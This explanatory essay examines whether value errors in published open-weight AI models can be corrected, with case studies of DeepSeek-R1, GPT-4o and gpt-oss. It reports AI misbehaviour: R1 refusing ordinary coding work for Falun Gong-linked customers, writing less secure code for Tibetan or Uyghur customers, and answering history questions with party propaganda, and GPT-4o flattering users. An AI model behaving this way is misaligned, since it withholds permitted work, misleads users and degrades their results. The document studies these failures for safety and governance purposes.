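# Can value errors in open-weight AI models be corrected after release?

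## What is a value error in a published model?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China publish models this way, as does OpenAI in the United States with its gpt-oss models. The weights of a hosted model stay on the servers of the developer or a provider, and users send text in and get text back. If someone finds a fault in a hosted model, its owner can replace the faulty version for every user at once (a rollback, if the replacement is an earlier version). A developer that has published its weights can publish better ones, but the old copies stay on other people's machines.

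The fault at issue here is a fault in the model's values, and the problem is whether anyone can put it right after publication.

### Weights, training and copies

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Write $\theta$ for the full set of weights. In training, a program runs the model on examples, measures with a number $L$ how far its output falls short of the wanted output, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers $L$:

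$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text. They then continue with smaller sets of chosen examples, and with rewards for answers that human or automated graders prefer, and this later phase does much to settle what the model will decline to do and how it treats a contested subject. When they stop, they save $\theta$ to a file.

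Running the model only reads that file. It doesn't compute $L$ or write a new $\theta$. A user who corrects a model in conversation may well get a better next answer, because the correction is now part of the model's input text, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Products with a "memory" save notes and feed them back in as text, which also leaves the weights unchanged. To make a lasting change in the model itself, somebody has to train it again.

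Anyone who has the file of an open-weight model and enough computing power can change the model. The most common method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data. People also merge the weights of several models, compress a model so that it runs on cheaper machines, or train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. A model made in any of these ways is a derivative of the published one.

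### What counts as a value

A value here means a stable tendency of a model or a person to favour some outcomes or conduct over others across situations. A model can have a value in this sense whether or not it has inner experience. Testing for one means varying the situation while holding everything else fixed, and repeating the test often enough to average out the randomness in the model's answers. One odd reply is weak evidence, so studies of political slant collect thousands of answers. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,200 by putting 1,200 questions to two models in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English.

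A value error is a value that the developer did not intend, or that careful judges reject on inspection. Three other problems look similar. A capability hazard is a dangerous ability, such as giving competent help with a pathogen, which even a model with excellent values could have. In misuse, the user has the bad purpose, and the model may be doing exactly what the user asked. A simple mistake comes from a lack of skill, not from what the model favours.

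In practice, it is hard to tell a value error from a lack of skill, because a security hole in code looks the same whatever caused it. Comparing cases separates the two. If a model writes sound code for one customer and worse code for another on the same task, it has the skill and something else is causing the difference.

### Why the literature is mostly about misuse

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set out five research objectives in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, three of which address harmful tampering, meaning changes that strip out a model's safeguards or add dangerous abilities. They have good reasons to focus on tampering. Users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. Developers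 of the strongest closed models also report that their systems are approaching critical risk thresholds, and estimates cited in the paper put open models perhaps 6 to 12 months behind.

The broader surveys show a similar tendency. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a category for malfunctions, where a value error would naturally fit. But the 2026 edition was narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier of capability, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, among other matters.

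Misuse does not cover the case where someone asks an ordinary question in good faith and gets a slanted answer or a worse piece of work. That user would apply a correction if it were easy. So the ability to retrain a downloaded model, which is a threat when the user is malicious, may be the remedy when the fault is in the model. But unlike a misuser, who already knows what he wants, a well-meaning user first has to know that something is wrong.

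### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its model R1 in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion weights and is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate working before it answers. Journalists soon noticed that it did not answer some questions. A *Guardian* article of 28 January 2025 reported that the product worked well until the newspaper's writers asked about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan.

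That observation alone could not show whether the fault was in the model, since a hosted service can put a filter around a model. DeepSeek's service apparently had one. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited R1 by submitting 646 politically sensitive topics through DeepSeek's own interface in February and March 2025. Some produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk", with no answer from the model. Someone running the weights at home would presumably never see that message.

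The slant was in the weights as well. In *R1dacted*, published about four months after R1, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that it persisted when people ran the model privately. They needed to separate this behaviour from ordinary safety refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, mostly because the requests were harmful in themselves. So they collected new questions, nearly 90% of them from Reddit and Twitter, removed any that at least one of three reference models flagged as unsafe, and kept the roughly 10,030 English prompts that only R1 refused or deflected. On 97.3% of these, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock positive statement about China; on the rest it refused outright. For example, when asked for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement,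 it declared that Taiwan has always belonged to China. Because the set includes only prompts that triggered the behaviour, it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

### The American government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's office for testing AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, about eight months after R1 came out, compares R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks concern skill and security. CAISI had to write its own test for political slant because, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, no standard one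 exists.

Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the test had 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The headline result is that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives V3.1's rates as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models, but these figures don't cover R1. The fourfold ratio therefore fits V3.1's Chinese answers, while in English the gap is closer to twofold.

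CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the slant it measured was in the models and not in a filter around them. The score measures only agreement with one party's narratives, so it would miss a slant in any other direction, and the American models' low scores do not show that they are neutral. The evaluation was also part of a political programme. The release quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates", and the questions covered a subject on which DeepSeek was bound to do badly. I still trust the direction of the finding, because academic groups outside that programme found the same thing months earlier.

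### CrowdStrike's study of code

CrowdStrike sells security software, so it may benefit from a finding that AI-written code is unsafe. Its study is still the more interesting of the two for this question, because it looked for effects of political training in responses to prompts that didn't ask about politics.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variants of the standing instruction that precedes a user's request. The variants told the model who the code was for, such as a financial institution, an industrial control system based in Tibet, or an organisation run by Uyghurs, though this was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model, to the 671-billion-weight R1 with no service around it. A second language model then graded the code from 1 (exceptionally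 secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

With no such additions, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. When the customer was Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused to write the code 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In several of these cases, R1 wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning before refusing.

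The 27.2% comes from fifty tasks run five times each, or 250 answers per variant, so the comparison is between 68 vulnerable answers and about 48. If the answers are treated as independent, which favors the finding, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred, and over a hundred other variants had the same opportunity to produce one. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. Similar effects across several related subjects are better evidence than any single variant, but the write-up gives the rate for only one of them. The grader agreed with a human on 91% of 85 randomly chosen answers, which is decent in general, but the check was too small to show whether it graded the politically loaded cases more harshly.

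If the effect is real, it is hard to describe as a lack of skill, because the same model did the same tasks better for other customers. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for Tibetans. It suggests that training for loyalty to the party's line gave certain names a bad association, which then affected unrelated work, but says it lacks the information to test this.

The study appeared on 20 November 2025, ten months after R1's release. The experiment was already public by 17 September, the date of the OECD AI incident monitor's entry *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025). Journalists found the refusals within days of R1's release, but the weak code took about eight months to surface. A developer in Lhasa who received it in the meantime had no reason to suspect anything.

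### Whose error?

DeepSeek probably meant R1 to follow the party line. CrowdStrike points to Chinese rules requiring generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek's later conduct fits this explanation, since its R1-0528 update made the slant worse. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled version DeepSeek had released up to then. In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

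So the political answers count as a value error only because careful judges reject them, which raises the question of which judges should count, since a Chinese regulator would accept them. I think a refusal to describe what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 fails for anyone who judges an answer by whether the person asking learns the facts, whatever Washington's opinion. The weakened code is a clearer example, since nobody defends it and the developer presumably never wanted it, but the evidence for it is thinner. The problem is also not limited to China. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's finding alongside the behaviour of a model from Elon Musk's xAI.

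### Three claims

People who worry about value errors in open-weight models tend to call the errors permanent. That description combines three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

1. The developer cannot patch the copies. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's GPT-4o, a hosted model that the company returned to an earlier version in 2025 after an update made it excessively flattering, with gpt-oss-120b, whose release nobody can reverse.
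2. Old versions persist. People go on using the faulty model after its error is known and a better one is available.
3. Errors pass into derivatives. A model that someone fine-tunes or distils from the faulty one has the fault too.

The claim about patching is close to true by definition, but the problem it describes is harmless if users move on quickly. The claim about persistence can be checked by counting, and R1 is now old enough for the count to be informative. Early signs suggest that derivatives can inherit errors. CrowdStrike found the bias in a smaller distilled R1, often in a more extreme form, and *Guided Intelligence*, a report from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, says that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. However, the search company Perplexity retrained R1 and published the result as R1 1776, so an error can persist in the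 original while someone else corrects a copy.

Even if all three claims hold, a published model may not be worse off than a person. Its values stop changing when training stops, while people seem to go on learning how to behave. But perhaps an adult's values are mostly settled and hold up without much help, in which case a model published with good values would lack nothing important. Or perhaps decent adults stay decent partly because friends, colleagues and courts keep correcting them, and would drift if everyone stopped. If so, a model that nobody can correct is missing something that every decent person has had. Shard theory, an account of how rewards build up values in people and AI systems, bears on which is true, as does much ordinary psychology.

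## What can a developer still do once the weights are out?

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. The comparison is a useful starting point because the same company made both, with the same skills and presumably the same wish to fix its mistakes.

### GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, led it to flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not intended this, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Its early explanation was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

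OpenAI began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, which reduced the problem considerably without changing the weights. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to do anything to get the fix.

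OpenAI could do this because it controlled the copy in service and could also watch people use it. Its tests before launch had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but nobody had written a test for sycophancy. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched anyway. It changed its mind after seeing two days of public use. A developer that publishes weights loses this visibility as well as control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count the loss of visibility among the main risks of open release. They have no incentive to exaggerate it, since the framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself.

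OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Casper and colleagues count more than 3 million downloads of it a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that once weights are public, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

Some gpt-oss users, like ChatGPT users, can have a faulty model replaced for them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered the models through Microsoft's cloud service as well as for download. A cloud provider can replace a faulty version for its own customers, but Microsoft would decide whether to do so. The same paper points out that the American government can run gpt-oss on classified machines with no network connection, without any relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. OpenAI's inability to reach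 that copy is a reason for the government to choose the model, but it also means that someone would have to physically bring any correction to the machines.

### A corrected version or a patch

The most obvious remedy is to train a better model and publish that. Tse and colleagues, like Bengio and colleagues, observe that such updates work only if the people downstream choose to adopt them. Some programs would update automatically, however, because a program that loads a model by name from Hugging Face normally looks for the newest files. If a developer overwrote the faulty weights there, these programs would load the new ones the next time they started with an internet connection. Hugging Face also keeps a history of versions, so programs that ask for a fixed version would still get the old weights. Copies saved elsewhere or converted to another format would not change either.

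Overwriting has a cost, since it changes the behaviour of other people's products without their consent, and a company that has tested one version may not want a different one to appear overnight. DeepSeek gave R1-0528 a repository and a name of its own, and left R1's January weights where they were. Anyone who wanted the update had to notice it and switch. (Those who did so got a model that kept more strictly to the party line, so a new version is not always a correction.)

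A smaller fix is an adapter, a file of extra weights that a program adds to the original ones. In the most common kind, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a table of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 16, then $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000, which is less than 1% as many. So a developer could train the correction once, at its own expense, and publish it as a download that is tiny beside the model. For a model as large as R1, that is a real saving for the user.

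The developer trains the adapter $BA$ to fit one set of weights $W$. Someone who has already fine-tuned the model has $W + \Delta$, and applying the adapter gives $W + \Delta + BA$, a model that nobody has tested. It may behave well, but the developer can't promise that. The adapter doesn't work on a smaller distilled model, because the weight matrices are a different size. Only people who still run the original model can use the adapter safely, and they are also the people who could most easily switch to a new version.

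The simplest patch is a recommended system prompt, which can be used with any copy, including fine-tuned ones, and is free to distribute. OpenAI also changed its system prompt on the Sunday night, but it could insert the new prompt into every conversation. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish the text and hope that people use it.

### Taking the repository down

A developer can also delete the model from the sites where people find it. This doesn't affect existing copies, but it should reduce the number of new ones. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. It should work better on well-meaning users, who matter most for a value error and would presumably take whatever the official page offers. However, two withdrawals from 2024 suggest that removal works less well than this reasoning implies.

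Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of a Mistral AI model, in mid-April 2024 and took it down within hours. In an apology dated 16 April and reproduced by Android Authority, the team explained that it had not released a model for months, did not know the new procedure well and had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model before it was removed, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face.

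The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, describes a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed that a model withdrawn over toxicity must be toxic. OctoAI kept hosting WizardLM-2 under another name and had a testing firm, Vijil, run 9,900 provocative prompts on it. The model passed an average of 98.33% of the tests across nine categories, compared with 89.46% for the Mistral model that Microsoft had built it from. OctoAI also reports that WizardLM-2 beat an earlier Mistral chat model, which it says scored 92.93%, but that figure must be a mistake, because the chat model's nine category scores are all above 95% and average about 98.5%. So WizardLM-2 was roughly as inoffensive as an ordinary chat model of the time. OctoAI had a commercial interest in good scores, but if they are even approximately right, the re-uploaded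 copies did little harm. That was luck, because the people who re-uploaded the model had not seen any such results.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, had been public for much longer, since Runway published it in October 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links used for the Stable Diffusion models' training data, included more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Runway deleted its repository from Hugging Face in August 2024, although the timing doesn't prove that the finding was the reason. By then people had been building on the model for nearly two years. Other users put up a mirror, and software that had downloaded the model from Runway's repository needed only a new address.

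In both cases, the people who restored the copies wanted their software to keep working or were curious; they were not criminals or determined misusers. Deleting the official page also removes the one place where most new users would see a notice about the fault, since a mirror keeps only what its owner chooses to copy. If the fault is a slant and not a danger to life, leaving the page up with a prominent warning and a link to a better version may well protect more people.

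### Licence terms

A developer can attach conditions to the weights, and could in principle require users to update. Under the licence of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. A developer could invoke such a clause against a company that sells a product with a known fault, but for a person running the model at home it is in effect only a request.

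Most developers reserve no legal right to recall a model after release. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences, which let users do almost anything, while 17.8% have custom terms that include an acceptable-use policy. The most common licence is Apache 2.0, used by 223 models. It grants its rights irrevocably and, according to the paper's legal analysis, does not allow limits on later use. OpenAI released gpt-oss under this licence, so it gave up the legal means of recalling the model as well as the practical ones.

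Where restrictions do exist, they would have to carry over to derivative models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured whether they do in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They collected the records of all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted about 1.03 million links between a model and one derived from it. They then classified each licence by whether it contained ethical restrictions, such as a ban on use for surveillance. Their classifier was about 95% accurate on 200 licences labelled by a language model and a human. They took the 1,916 models that had such restrictions and no parent, and traced 133,812 descendants through up to ten generations.

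The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. If $h$ is the number of steps from the original, the fitted curve is

$$R(h) = 2^{-h/1.31}$$

which gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Xu and colleagues also asked how often an auditor could tell from public records whether any restriction still applied. The answer was 38% of cases after one step and 9% after seven. In between, the figure rose above 50% at some points, so the decline is not smooth, perhaps because different families of models dominate at different depths. They call the seventh step the governance horizon, since from there on at least 80% of descendants have no usable record.

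Xu and colleagues studied what the public pages show, and they stress that an obligation can persist in law after everyone has stopped mentioning it. But a user who can't see an obligation is unlikely to comply with it, and more obligations disappear from view when a model is built into a finished application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. Where a model had a machine-learning licence that restricts use, only 4.2% of the applications built on it kept a licence of that kind, and most of the rest switched to a permissive one. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, and 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped it.

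Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to the way people reuse models. They ran a similar analysis on PyPI, the main library of Python packages, starting from packages whose licence requires derived work to stay equally free. Restrictiveness there fell from 1.00 to 0.42 over two steps and then levelled off instead of heading for zero. A Python program names the packages it needs in a machine-readable list and fetches them from their source. A fine-tuned model contains an altered copy of its parent's weights, and it has a record of the parent only if somebody wrote one. So when the author of a Python package fixes a bug, programs that refer to the package can receive the fix, but a fine-tuned model has no link through which it could receive a change to its parent.

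### A public warning

The remaining option is to warn users. A warning needs no access to the copies, and it can help someone whose copy came from a mirror or is on an offline machine, provided they hear of it and know which model they are running. People know which model they are running less often than one might expect. Licence restrictions are the closest thing to a warning on a model's page that anyone has measured, and a warning would probably do no better, because model pages have a standard field for the licence but none for known value errors.

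A developer can still warn users, and a warning is more useful against a value error than against misuse. Announcing that certain prompts defeat a model's safeguards helps people who want to misuse it. But if a developer announces that its model writes worse code when the customer is Tibetan, programmers can leave the customer out of the prompt. Users who knew of the effect CrowdStrike reported in R1 could have avoided it this way, without retraining the model. This doesn't work for broader faults, such as a habit of flattery.

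Developers can still contact some users directly. On Hugging Face, they can require a name and e-mail address before download, which gives them a list of direct recipients. They can also search for derivatives that name the model as their parent and leave a message on each page. A platform could do this more thoroughly, because the records of descent used to track licences could also carry a notice about a fault. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that every repository must declare a licence, with "restricted" as the default where no ancestor had one. With 75% enforcement, the governance horizon rose from 7 steps to about 20 on average, though the simulated runs ranged from 8 to more than 30. A weaker rule, under which models only inherit their parents' terms, had no effect below 50% enforcement, because many family lines begin with a model that has no stated licence.

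All this depends on the developer accepting that there is a fault. The public warnings about R1 have come from outsiders, not from DeepSeek. Even a willing developer can inform users poorly. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information.

### What a regulator can order

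The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the most explicit powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include large language models. Under Article 93 it may ask the company that puts a model on the market to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

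Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, and the Act has no separate definition for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, or taking it out of service or disabling it there. A provider of open weights can stop its own supply by deleting its repository, but mirrors will remain, as they did for Microsoft. It mostly can't recall the weights, because it can't disable downloaded copies remotely and often doesn't know who holds them. Returning a file also means little when the provider still has the original. The Commission can penalise a provider for not doing what it could have done, but it can't remove the copies by giving orders to a company that has no access to them.

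National market surveillance bodies can also order the operator of a particular AI system to correct, withdraw or recall it if it presents a risk. This power would cover a bank whose customer assistant runs on a faulty model, but not someone who runs the same weights at home, since the Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

A value error may also not be serious enough for the Commission to act. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and the Act defines that risk as involving large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Systematic slant in a very widely used model might meet that standard. Weaker code for a few groups of customers probably would not, although those customers would be worse off from it than from the slant.

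Under the EU's test, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a rough threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Someone who repairs a faulty model can therefore publish the result without taking on those duties, which helps correction. But a company that fine-tunes the same model for another purpose and passes the fault on doesn't become the provider either. The original developer remains the provider but can't change the company's copy.

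According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models accepts that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks. Tse and colleagues similarly say in their own framework that if a model turns out to be unacceptably risky after publication, the response has to come from platforms, hosts and downstream developers.

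In China, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 14 September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell people who download a model about its risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. (Their text calls the document version 2.0 but their bibliography cites version 3.0, so the wording may come from the earlier version.) The framework is guidance and gives no power to recall a model. The recommended notices would appear on model pages, where Xu and colleagues found that restrictions fade within two or three generations. The notices are also unlikely to mention a slant like R1's, which agrees with what Chinese rules require of AI services.

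## How long do old versions stay in use?

Even if a developer can't recall a faulty model, people may stop using it. Old copies may exist indefinitely, but they give slanted answers only when someone runs them. The harm therefore depends on how many requests the old version still receives, and for how long. Nobody counts those requests across all copies, so the evidence comes indirectly from download totals, companies that pass requests on to open models, and scientific papers.

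### Old models on the download lists

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models, mostly through Hugging Face. As of 23 May 2026, the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion weights was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from July 2024, with 152.4 million downloads. Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, from 2023, had 58.7 million, and a version of Meta's Llama 2 from July 2023 had 31.2 million. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek's original R1 had the most downloads, at 24.8 million. R1-0528, an update released four months later, had 8.8 million.

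These are lifetime totals, so a model that everyone abandoned in 2025 would keep its place on the list. Total downloads of Meta's Llama models rose from 323.7 million at the start of September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, or about 25 million a month. Meta's newest family at the time, Llama 4, came out in April 2025, so nearly all of those downloads were of models at least five months old. The rate is probably too high, because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their data only up to July 2025.

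Older models also led downloads in Hugging Face's own figures for 2026. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), no model released that year was among the 25 most downloaded between January and August. The analyst firm theCUBE Research adds that only one model was in the top 25 for both downloads and "likes" from users. Users liked new and famous models, but the downloads went to small, stable ones that companies had already built into their products. However, theCUBE's example of such a model turns text into numbers for a search engine. It never answers a question, so it has little scope for the kind of value error R1 has.

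### What a download count misses

Hugging Face counts a download when a computer requests a particular file from a model's page. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the public figure doesn't separate people from automated programs or merge repeat requests by one user. A company whose test program fetches the same model every night can therefore add hundreds of downloads a year without anyone reading the model's answers.

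*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs to correct for some of this. It covered 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Models from before 2023 still had a disproportionate share of downloads, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to outdated software that keeps loading them without using them. For example, the automated tests of vLLM, a popular program for running models, fetch a small Meta model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

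To remove such traffic, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. That filter suits their question of who holds power in the market for open models, but it makes the data useless for measuring persistence because it discards all use of old models, whether real or automated. The unfiltered data has the opposite problem, since it includes the automated traffic along with real use. Totals also depend a great deal on the counting method. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, more than Lambert and Brand count for all Llama models since November 2023.

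Download counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand point out that a company may download a model once, store it on its own machines and serve any number of customers from that copy. Cloud providers do the same, and many Chinese users get their models from another site, ModelScope.

If a developer overwrites a model's weights with a corrected version, most of the automated programs that inflate download counts would load the new weights on their own. Private copies, which the counts leave out, would keep the old weights, so a correction is least likely to reach the use that the counts miss.

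### How fast use falls

Companies that route requests to models can measure actual use. OpenRouter, an American company that gives its customers access to many models, supplied Lambert and Brand with the ten most used open models for each month. Llama models received 37.4% of the traffic in January 2025 and none by August, though the zero means only that no Llama model was still in the top ten. People were downloading Llama models by the million in the same period. The difference is probably because OpenRouter customers can switch models by changing a name in the request, while switching is much harder for someone who has built a product around a private copy.

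DeepSeek's models lasted longer there. Lambert and Brand write that V3 and R1 had up to 75.6% of OpenRouter's open-model traffic in June 2025 and 31.1% in January 2026. If their share fell at a steady rate, its half-life was about five and a half months. This estimate is rough, partly because the report elsewhere attributes the 31.1% to all DeepSeek models, including newer ones, which would mean V3 and R1 fell faster. Their share could also have shrunk while their number of requests held steady, if total traffic was growing.

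*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers a Chinese equivalent, AI Ping, for the last three months of 2025. Nearly nine in ten requests came from inside China. Among the 16 model families displayed, the one labelled DeepSeek-V3/R1 was still first, with 32.0% of requests, ahead of the newer V3.2 with about 25%. Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model from 2024, also kept some of its traffic after Alibaba had released successors. Several of the paper's authors work for AI Ping, which has no obvious interest in making old models look popular. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their single snapshot can't show how quickly users leave a version. The V3/R1 label may also cover later updates of both models.

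An earlier study tried to predict the whole course of a model's popularity. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers gather citations. The number of fine-tuned versions of a model $t$ months after release is

$$c(t) = m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1\right)$$

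where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter $\mu$ sets how soon interest peaks, $\sigma$ how slowly it fades, and $\lambda$ how attractive the model is overall, while $m$ is a scale that they set to 1. Since $\Phi$ never exceeds 1, the total must level off at $m(e^\lambda - 1)$. The formula thus assumes that interest in every model dies away.

Bhandari and colleagues also applied the formula to downloads. From R1's first 20 days, they predicted 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, about 50 times what Lambert and Brand counted after 16 months. The formula also failed to fit the fine-tuning records of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which later became the two most downloaded models of their size. It may have been too early to fit a curve to those records, but a formula that fails on the models people kept using is a poor guide to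 how long models stay in use.

The best measurement of how model use declines comes from scientific research. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through about 108,500 papers that cite them, using a language model to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use typically rises, peaks and falls. Lifespan, defined as the time yearly use stays above half its peak, is associated with release year and is 23% shorter for each later year. Models from 2019 peaked four years after release, compared with a year and a half for those from 2023.

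Trišović's curve for the 2023 models also shows how quickly use declines after its peak. Measured as a share of the peak, use falls by about $0.45\,t^2$ in the following $t$ years, so it takes about a year to halve ($\sqrt{0.5/0.45} \approx 1.05$). Scientists may be slower to switch than other users, since changing model halfway through a project makes earlier results hard to compare with later ones. The trend towards shorter lives may be somewhat exaggerated, because the data include only models that had already peaked and so leave out, for example, any 2023 model that will peak in 2027. She reports that the trend still holds when she restricts the models' minimum age.

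Hugging Face (2026) gives a much shorter figure, citing research by Choksi and colleagues which found that engagement with an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Engagement on a website is closer to attention than to use, so six weeks is better read as how long people keep talking about a model.

### Why operators stay

Li and colleagues suggest that once a model version has passed a company's own tests, with prompts tuned to it and costs under control, it remains the safe choice even after a nominally better one appears. Their data can't prove this, but the explanation is plausible. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims, for example, might spend weeks adjusting the instructions until the model returns every date in the format that the next program requires. A new version may be more capable but write dates differently, so the insurer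 would have to repeat its tests and perhaps rewrite the instructions to replace a model that already works.

A value error does little to change this calculation. The insurer's tests check whether claims are sorted properly, and a model with R1's slant on Taiwan would pass them. Even an operator who has heard about the fault may decide it doesn't affect claims. That is probably right for R1's political answers, but CrowdStrike reported weaker code in tasks that had nothing to do with politics.

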